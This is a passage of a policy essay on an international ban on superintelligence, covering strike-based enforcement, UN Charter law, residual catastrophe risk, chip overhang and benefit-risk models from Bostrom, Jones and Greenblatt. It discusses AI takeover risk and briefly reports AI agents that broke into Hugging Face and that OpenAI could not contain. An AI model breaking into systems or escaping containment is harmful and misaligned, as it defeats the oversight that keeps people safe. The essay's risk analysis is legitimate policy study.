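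A delay of a year or two could be more valuable in AI if researchers used it to make progress on safety or diplomats used it to reach an agreement. It could also be less valuable, because better algorithms would let the target repeat its project with fewer chips. Neither case suggests that one strike would end a determined government's programme.

### Four practical objections

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected to MAIM in 2025 that rivals can't see AI progress well enough to know when to attack. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what the model inside has learned. A government might strike too late, or attack a harmless project out of fear. Supporters can reply that spies would also steal documents and recruit staff, and that a state can deter a rival without perfect information if the rival is unsure how much the state knows. This reply holds up reasonably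 well for a huge project but poorly for a sudden discovery by a small team.

It is also unclear which activity would trigger an attack. A rival could automate slightly more of its research every month without taking a step that seemed worth a war. Nuclear powers have often left their red lines vague, but they can at least recognise a nuclear explosion. The MIRI draft's numerical limits are clearer because they define in advance what counts as a violation. But the calculation above suggests that a clear line is not enough if crossing it does little harm.

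The target could also protect itself. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain, and a government could do the same with a data centre or spread its chips over many sites. Even a successful strike on the chips would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. But underground construction takes years and is often visible, large facilities still need power and cooling, and scattered chips are harder to train on together. Scher and colleagues also point out that if governments dismantled existing chips and chip factories, which their draft does not propose, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others time to act.

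Threatening a nuclear power is much harder. If the United States tried to bomb China's leading AI laboratories, neither side could be confident that the fighting would stop there. Nuclear weapons don't always prevent conventional attacks. Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian strategic bombers in June 2025 without provoking a nuclear response, but Russia was already at war with Ukraine, and the bombers were only part of its nuclear force. Neither superpower could safely force the other to join a ban, which is why consent matters so much. If both joined, they could put enormous pressure on almost any other country.

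### The law on the use of force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if using force in a given case would be illegal, so would threatening to use it. A country that publicly warns it will bomb foreign data centres could therefore break the law even if it never bombs them.

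Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on it and argues that the speed and scale of the danger may justify acting first. Many lawyers accept that a state may respond to an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the *Caroline* case of 1837, after which US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Training a model is not an armed attack, and the feared harm might be months away or never happen. A supporter could answer that a state facing extinction would have no later chance to defend itself. That is a serious argument for changing the law, but it goes well beyond what most lawyers now accept.

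Governments faced the same argument after the Osirak bombing, which Israel said was meant to prevent a future nuclear attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the bombing as a clear violation of the Charter. But it imposed no sanctions, so Israel faced few consequences for breaking the law.

A treaty on superintelligence could not by itself make it legal to use force against a state that refuses to join. Its members could agree not to treat strikes on one another as aggression, but they could not give up a non-party's rights on its behalf. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under other treaties. The clearest legal route is Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council declare a threat to peace and then authorise sanctions or military action. Even if the United States and China both supported such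 a resolution, Russia, Britain or France could veto it. Relying on this route would give a ban a much stronger legal basis than the MIRI draft's right to strike without permission, but a single veto could prevent its members from acting in time.

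## The risk of catastrophe that remains under a ban

A ban on superintelligence would leave some residual risk, meaning the probability of a catastrophe that remains once a rule is in force. A catastrophe here means extinction, permanent loss of human control, or a disaster that kills billions. Zero tolerance determines how courts treat an act, but other things may go wrong, and people may still commit the act, just as people commit murder even though every country forbids it.

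### Five ways a ban could fail

A catastrophe could still happen if:

1. a covert project, or one in a country outside the agreement, builds a superintelligence;
2. a project that the law permits creates one by accident;
3. AI too weak to count as superintelligence causes a catastrophe through misuse or failure;
4. an attempt to enforce the ban starts a major war;
5. the ban ends or collapses, and developers rush to build what it had forbidden.

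Some of the most detailed work on covert projects comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which American and Chinese restrictions delay superintelligence until 2040. Under this plan, which the group calls Plan A and Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown", companies keep building better AI under supervision.

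A discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence) if it started a year before the deal and both governments acted competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later. At full speed, that many chips could repeat the computation behind Grok 4 in about four days.

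According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group still thinks a project of this size would need more than a decade to become dangerous. In their interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox summarise his view that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with legal ones. Under a ban, a covert project would probably advance more slowly because it would have fewer published ideas to copy. But it could take the lead with much less, because there would be no legal projects to keep pace with. The group's members disagreed about this model while writing it and still consider it very uncertain.

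Existing chip controls have leaked badly. TSMC made more than three million advanced chip dies for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in violation of American rules, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress. A treaty with inspectors in Chinese data centres should do better than controls that China opposes.

The risk of an accident depends mainly on the safety margin. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Even MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would not be robust if researchers developed a kind of AI that needs far less computation than deep learning, according to the treaty's own commentary. The British draft has no compute cap, so its margin is probably narrower.

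A ban on superintelligence alone would do little about weaker AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent, and someone could use similar systems to attack infrastructure or help design a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues think people would probably survive such disasters. Their compute cap would limit the danger by stopping general-purpose models from improving, while a ban on superintelligence alone would let the danger grow.

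The chance of a war over enforcement depends on how often governments use force. If they bombed a foreign data centre once every 50 years on average, and each strike had a 5% chance of escalating, the yearly chance of a wider war would be 0.1%.

Arms-control treaties give mixed evidence on how long a ban would last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START and New START limits on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, until the last expired in 2026, while the Iran deal lasted only a few years. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. A ban could also end because governments repealed it or wrongly decided that superintelligence had become safe.

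These parts overlap. Suspicion of a covert project might provoke a strike, and the resulting war might end the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day compare the risk of someone else's covert project with the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Even a false rumour of a covert project could therefore cause the agreement to collapse. To avoid counting one catastrophe several times, analysts could assign each to the first failure without which it would not have happened, and then add the parts.

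### How yearly risks add up

A small yearly risk becomes a large one if the ban has to last for decades. If the yearly risk is r, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is 1 − (1 − r)^T. The percentages below are illustrative:

| Years under the ban | 1% a year | 0.2% a year | 0.2% at first, doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% | 3% |
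| 20 | 18% | 4% | 8% |
| 30 | 26% | 6% | 18% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% | 58% |

In the last column, the yearly risk passes 1% after about 23 years and is close to 6% by year 50. Something like this could happen if the limits in a ban never changed, because cheating would get cheaper. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and chips gave a third more computation for the same money each year, a covert project could do four times as much with the same budget each year, and about 1,000 times as much after five years.

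According to Astral Codex Ten, once the hardware in an ordinary university is enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide a few supercomputers, and rival governments would have to trust each other because they could no longer rely on inspections. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to use the delay to solve the safety problems within a decade or two.

The yearly risk could also fall, and over a long period, whether it rises or falls matters more than where it starts. Governments could tighten the limits, a ban on research would slow progress in algorithms, and inspection might improve. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo's team says that lie detectors and monitoring that protects privacy could leave the world better prepared in a few decades. If the yearly risk started at 0.2% and halved every ten years, the total risk would never reach 3%, however long the ban lasted. If it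 started at 1% and fell at the same rate, the total would be only about 14%.

### The overhang

Chips and ideas that developers can't use during a ban may accumulate into an "overhang" that they can use once it ends. Suppose a ban freezes training for ten years while the world's stock of AI chips grows tenfold and researchers discover methods that are ten times as efficient. If the ban then collapsed, a developer could start with the equivalent of 100 times as much computing power as it had before the ban. It might jump from a harmless model to a superintelligence without building any of the intermediate models in which researchers could have seen signs of danger.

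Kokotajlo accepts that this is a problem for his own plan. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that if the deal broke down, developers would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Tom Davidson, another researcher, called these extra chips "dry tinder", according to *Additional research for Plan A*.

The overhang argument is easy to overstate. A ban would not make AI arrive any earlier, because without it developers would have used the same chips and ideas as they appeared. The added danger is that progress would come all at once. A ten-year delay followed by a jump could still be safer than steady progress if researchers learned enough about controlling AI in the meantime. If they learned nothing, the delay would postpone the danger and might make it worse.

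Governments can also stop the stock of chips and ideas from building up. The MIRI draft would limit the supply of new ideas but not of chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could use the existing chips to break out of the agreement quickly. The British draft doesn't limit the number of chips either.

Kokotajlo would let companies build new data centres, which would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. Each superpower could hold a kill switch for the other's chips. Or they could build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its territory. This would work only if the switches were reliable and leaders in a crisis were willing to lose property worth trillions of dollars. A simpler method is to make fewer chips. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's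 scenario guessed that heavily restricting the chip supply could by itself gain 15 to 30 years, even if algorithms kept slowly improving.

If governments agree to end a ban, they can raise the limits in small steps and stop when something goes wrong. This safeguard doesn't work if the ban collapses.

### Published estimates

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, compared five levels of political will to deal with the danger. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no effort. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gives a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt his Plan A, and a 5% to 20% chance that they adopt anything like it.

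Both figures are personal judgements about a long slowdown that ends with somebody building superintelligence. They include the risk from building it, which a ban would postpone or rule out, so they don't measure the risk that would remain under a ban that held. Greenblatt's figures also cover only takeover by AI, so they omit the risk of a war over enforcement.

MIRI's technical governance team has rated several risks under different policies, though only in words. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives these ratings, in which "lock-in" means a harmful political order that becomes permanent:

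| Policy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| American government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the opinions of a team that favours a halt. The low rating for the risk of war under a halt is the most doubtful, because MIRI's later draft treaty would let members bomb data centres. The team presumably expects that countries that had agreed to stop would rarely need to do so. The rating looks reasonable if the United States and China both join willingly, but much too optimistic if either has to be forced.

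### A comparison with no ban and with a probability cap

The same five parts can be used to compare a ban like MIRI's with a probability cap and with no special rule. The numbers below are invented. They give the chance of a catastrophe over 30 years, in percentage points:

| Cause of the catastrophe | No ban | Probability cap | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deliberately builds a superintelligence | 10 | 4 | 2 |
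| A project creates one by accident | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Weaker AI | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| War over AI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The rule collapses | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **17** | **11** | **9** |

In the first row, 3 of the 4 points under the cap come from projects that regulators wrongly approve, and 1 comes from projects that evade the rule. Under the ban, regulators approve no projects, but 2 points come from evasion because even a cautious developer has no legal way to go ahead. The last row is zero without a ban because there is no rule to collapse.

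The ban comes out slightly ahead here, but different assumptions change the order:

| Assumption | No ban | Probability cap | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 17 | 11 | 9 |
| Regulators make almost no wrong approvals | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| Evasion is four times as dangerous | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| Collapse of the ban is six times as dangerous | 17 | 11 | 19 |
| Superintelligence is a tenth as dangerous, but enforcing the ban is twice as likely to cause a war | 6.2 | 4.7 | 7.5 |

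The choice between a ban and a cap depends mostly on how accurate the risk estimates are, as in the earlier example of ten companies. If regulators approved three times as many dangerous projects as in the starting figures, the cap's total would be 17, no better than having no rule.

A large overhang could make the ban the worst of the three. With these figures, it does worse than no ban once the risk from a collapse exceeds 10 points. The last line of the table is closer to the view of sceptics such as LeCun. If superintelligence is not very dangerous, a ban prevents little harm, and enforcing it could easily cause more harm than the ban prevents.

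The comparison also assumes that governments could run each system. A cap, like a ban, needs inspectors and foreign cooperation, because a company refused permission in one country could move to another.

### Whether a ban accepts an unstated risk

A legislature that bans the development of superintelligence doesn't have to name an acceptable probability of catastrophe. But it still has to decide how many inspectors to pay for, how small a computing cluster to monitor and how much research to allow. Each decision leaves some risk that a stricter one would have removed. Parliament similarly accepts some road deaths that it could prevent by lowering the speed limit to 20 miles an hour everywhere.

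For example, when Scher described MIRI's proposed treaty in August 2025, it let owners keep up to about eight H100-equivalents without monitoring, but the draft published that November allows 16. The higher limit would spare more people from inspection, but it would also let a slightly larger hidden project escape notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. But it also describes the decision to keep existing chips running as an attempt to balance benefits and drawbacks, which means accepting some smaller chance of extinction.

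Supporters of a ban can object that failing to prevent something is different from accepting it. A government doesn't license murder by failing to stop every one, but a regulator who approves a project under a cap on risk shares responsibility for the result. This moral difference may be a good reason to prefer a ban when the risks are about equal. But the difference wouldn't protect anyone from a covert project, so legislators still need to know roughly how large the remaining risk is.

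Writing a figure for the residual risk into the law would create problems. Nobody could calculate it any more reliably than the risk from a single project. A developer might also treat the figure as an allowance and argue that a country that tolerates a 5% risk can tolerate another 0.1% from the developer's careful work, in which case the law would start to work like a cap on risk.

Legislators could avoid this by keeping the number out of the offence and publishing it in a regular review. The reviewers could report a range for the total risk, along with figures that are easier to check, such as the largest cluster inspectors might miss and how long it would take to train a dangerous model on it. If that time fell from ten years to three, legislators would have a reason to tighten the limits, even if they still disagreed about the probability of catastrophe.

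## Benefits given up and new risks created

A ban could lower the risk of catastrophe and still be a mistake. A safe superintelligence might cure diseases and slow ageing, and people it might have saved would die during a ban. Enforcing the ban could also create new dangers. The fifth premise of the case for prohibition is that the benefits lost do not outweigh the risk averted. Published estimates of the risk worth accepting for those benefits run from almost nothing to almost 100%, mainly because they are based on different groups of people and different values for the benefits.

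### Risk-risk tradeoffs

Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, studied rules that reduce one danger and increase another. They call the danger that regulators want to reduce the target risk, and the one they create or worsen the countervailing risk. For example, by 1997 passenger airbags in American cars had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, according to US government figures cited by Wiener (1998) in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*.

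Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of the book, summarises its four types of countervailing risk. A ban on superintelligence could produce all of them:

| Type | Meaning | Possible example under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | Some of the target risk returns | A careless covert project builds a superintelligence |
| Substitution | The same people face a different danger | A war over enforcement |
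| Transfer | Other people face the same danger | The ban collapses and a later generation rushes to build |
| Transformation | Other people face a different danger | A government uses inspection records against its critics |

A ban can also do harm by taking away benefits. Wiener mentions that banning asbestos prevents cancers but might cause road deaths if it deprives carmakers of the best brake lining.

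Graham and Wiener found that regulators tend to ignore harm to people outside their remit. An agency created to stop superintelligence would have this problem too, because nobody would blame its staff when a patient died of a disease that a superintelligence might have cured. Wiener concludes that regulators should neither ignore side effects nor refuse to tolerate any. A flat prohibition can be consistent with this, since legislators can weigh the side effects when they write the rule.

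### A break-even calculation

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end deaths from disease and ageing, that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that building it now carries a 20% risk of extinction. If developers build it now, each living person has an 80% chance of benefiting. If they wait a year and the risk falls to q, the chance is 0.9925 × (1 − q), because 0.75% of people will have died in the meantime. Waiting is better for those now alive if:

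0.9925 × (1 − q) > 0.8

This is true when q is below about 19.4%, so a year's delay only has to reduce the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. Longer delays have to achieve more:

| Delay | The 20% risk must fall below |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 19.4% |
| 5 years | 16.9% |
| 10 years | 13.7% |
| 20 years | 7.0% |
| 30 years | No reduction is enough |

After 30 years, slightly more than 20% of the people alive at the start would have died, so they would have done better to take the original gamble.

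Changing the assumptions for the one-year delay gives very different answers. The second and third rows below compare expected years of life, with death rates that stay constant:

| Assumption | The 20% risk must fall below |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence ends nearly all deaths | 19.4% |
| It halves the death rate | 19.8% |
| It cuts the death rate by a tenth | No fall needed |
| It ends nearly all deaths, and 1,000 future people count for each living one | 19.9994% |

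In the third case, no fall is needed because building a superintelligence would shorten the average life. On these assumptions, building it immediately lengthens the average life of people now alive only if the chance of extinction is smaller than the fractional cut in the death rate. A superintelligence that halved the death rate would therefore justify an extinction risk of up to 50%, if nothing else mattered and the only alternative was never to build it.

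Counting future generations makes the case for delay much stronger, because they lose everything if humanity dies out and almost nothing if the benefits arrive a year late. It helps the case for a permanent ban much less, because they would then never get the benefits. If life with a safe superintelligence were more than 1.25 times as good as life without one, a gamble with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of extinction would have a higher expected value than a permanent ban. Many people would still refuse to risk humanity on those odds. I don't think that is irrational, because in an expected-value calculation a 20% chance of losing everyone counts as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size.

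### Bostrom's two answers

Nick Bostrom has reached nearly opposite conclusions in two papers. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he counted everyone who could ever live. He estimated that if people could settle other galaxies, at least 100 trillion potential lives would be lost for each second of delay. He still put safety ahead of speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years, so whether humanity reaches them matters far more than when. He calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. His definition of existential catastrophe also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a permanent ban might qualify.

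Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If p is the chance of extinction, building it immediately raises life expectancy when:

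(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

The gamble is therefore worthwhile at any risk below about 97%. If a superintelligence would extend remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit falls to 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between building now and never building. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk each year and asks how long people should wait. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted online for discussion gives these delays, among many others:

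| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The falls are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%.

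Bostrom's death rate makes the delays too short. Forty years of remaining life corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75%. In his model the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after superintelligence. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, replacing 2.5% with 0.75% lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. Death rates will rise as the people now alive grow older, so 11 years is somewhat too long, but a rate of 1% still gives between eight and nine years. Even for someone who cares only about the living, then, a 20% risk could justify a delay of roughly a decade, provided that researchers used the time well.

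Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. Researchers would learn most during the pause because they could test the actual system. The plan only works if developers can contain a very dangerous system while they study it, and OpenAI could not contain much weaker agents in July 2026.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom recommends speed in many of his scenarios, but he says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. He leaves out future generations and warns that a full judgement would have to include them.

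### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk people should accept to become richer. He starts from the value Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. He then imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

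If an AI makes people 10% richer each year but has a 1% annual chance of killing everyone, they should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, ten being the ratio of the two rates. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, people should continue for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, they should not use the AI at all in either case.

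Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction much more than money does. Jones' second model has a single risk of extinction at the start, after which consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. With γ at 2, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite wealth raises it only to 7.1%, since people soon run out of things they badly want to buy. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%. Jones explains that deaths from disease and extinction are "in the same units", so saving lives can compensate for risking them in a way that wealth can't.

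He also found that giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In the case of infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect death rates, but rises from about 30% to 91% if AI halves them, because every later generation would live longer too.

Jones's 91% figure comes from comparing using AI with never using it. He notes that he left out safety research, and that waiting until the risk has fallen may be better. His results therefore count against a permanent ban much more than against a delay. Houlden later added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). In August 2025 he corrected a coding error that had affected the results, and the corrected version showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

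### Benefits that narrower AI could supply

In both models, all the medical progress comes from superintelligence, but some of it may not need superintelligence. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that can do almost nothing except predict the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug target for a deadly lung disease and to design a drug for it. In a 71-patient trial reported in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. The trial was small, but the drug shows that specialised AI can already contribute to new treatments.

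Miotti says that his proposed ban would not restrict AI for science, defence and the economy. This is easier to promise for a ban on superintelligence alone than for limits on less capable AI. The MIRI draft treaty would allow specialised medical AI but stop larger general-purpose models, which are also useful to researchers. Dario Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Such an AI might fall short of superintelligence and still exceed every compute limit in the draft laws and treaties.

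Narrow tools may also be too slow to produce what Bostrom describes. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues estimated in 1990 that curing every cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because people saved from one disease of old age soon die of another. Bostrom's 1,400 years would require treatments for ageing itself. He doubts that AI just below AGI would quickly reduce deaths, since new medicines need long trials. But a superintelligence's medicines would presumably need trials too, and in his models the death rate drops as soon as the superintelligence is launched, so he probably overestimates how many people now alive would benefit.

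He also points out that a treatment for ageing developed without AGI would make a long wait much less harmful. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might sensibly put off AGI for 50 years. A government that banned superintelligence could therefore reduce the harm caused by the ban by spending much more on ageing research and medical AI. Wiener would call this a "risk-superior" approach, because it reduces both dangers instead of reducing one by increasing the other.

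The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies, objects to the whole precautionary approach. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), ITIF's Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued that restricting AI because of speculative harms would slow economic growth, delay social benefits and make countries less competitive. They preferred to let people innovate and have governments deal with problems as they appear. This is sensible for an AI that screens job applications, because an employer can correct it or switch it off, but it would not work for a harm that left nobody to respond. The objection is more convincing against low limits on computing power, which would certainly stop useful products for only a possibility of preventing a catastrophe.

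### Dangers a ban could create

A superintelligence might also protect people from other disasters. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in ten from AI. If a safe superintelligence would eliminate the pandemic risk, each year of delay would reduce humanity's chance of survival by about 0.03 percentage points. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder reasons that people should wait as long as each year of safety work improves the odds of survival by more than other dangers reduce them. That condition is easy to meet, though it would become harder if pandemics became more likely. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and he thought selfish people should accept even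 more.

A permanent ban has no such limit, because the yearly risk from pandemics would continue indefinitely. At Ord's rate, the cumulative risk would pass 20% after about 660 years. This is a weak objection to banning superintelligence now, since people would have centuries to reconsider, but it is a reason to keep repeal possible.

The body that enforces a ban could itself become dangerous. Bostrom warns that a strong enough control system might push the world towards totalitarianism, and that an exception for national security would move AI from companies to armies and make coups easier. The MIRI draft would give two governments the decisive votes and have officials monitor both computers and researchers, and a permanent ban would make these powers permanent.

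Graham and Wiener asked a milder version of this question: who should resolve risk tradeoffs? They rejected a single powerful agency, which they called a "physician king", and preferred better decisions at every level. Esty disagreed, arguing that lobbyists would find it harder to influence a small group of experts. His argument supports having such a group set a technical limit on training runs. It is less persuasive for an authority that can search buildings or order airstrikes, because the main worry there is abuse, not a lack of expertise. A treaty could assign setting limits, commanding inspectors and deciding when to use force to separate bodies.

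Power could become even more concentrated without a ban, as Scher and colleagues argue, so people who fear tyranny have reasons to worry about both options. An inspectorate has the advantage that voters, courts and rival governments could still resist it.

A ban would also give a lead to anyone who cheated, and cheats are likely to be less careful. Suppose that without a ban, a fairly careful company would build superintelligence with a 20% risk of extinction, while a secret project that succeeded would carry a 60% risk. If the ban stops everybody else and the secret project has a 15% chance of success, the total risk of extinction is 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%. The ban would increase the risk only if the secret project's chance of success were above one in three. But even if the cheat kept control of its system, the countries that had obeyed the ban would have no comparable AI with which to resist.

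### Permanent ban or delay

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 instead of forbidding it permanently. Axios reports that under the plan, several companies in several countries would build up to superintelligence over perhaps a decade rather than a single year. They would publish almost everything except the models themselves, so that outsiders could check their safety work and no company or country would get far ahead. The AI Futures Project admits that its audience may not listen.

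The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti replied in September 2026 that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He is right if researchers would learn nothing in the extra years, and in that case slowing down would also delay the benefits of AI.

But Miotti's claim is too strong if researchers would use the time well. Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 75% with almost no safety effort and 7% with about ten years of it. If every takeover killed everyone, a person alive today would have a 25% chance of benefiting from superintelligence without a ten-year delay and about an 86% chance with one, even after allowing for ordinary deaths in those years. These estimates are one researcher's guesses, but the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk only from 75% to 70%.

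The models can support Miotti's position if safety research makes no progress. When Bostrom discounts future benefits by 3% a year and assumes that the risk never falls, the best choice is never to build superintelligence if the risk is 50% or more, but to build it immediately if the risk is 20%. A permanent ban is therefore reasonable for someone who believes that the danger is both very high and impossible to reduce, which is a much stronger belief than that superintelligence is too dangerous to build today.

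Even a temporary ban might last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each year's leaders might prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they were healthy and expected to live for decades. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain and less to lose from developing superintelligence sooner, but they would have little say in the decision. A worldwide ban makes this worse because no country could test whether the fears were justified. A national ban that one country can repeal carries less of this risk, though it also does less to stop development elsewhere.
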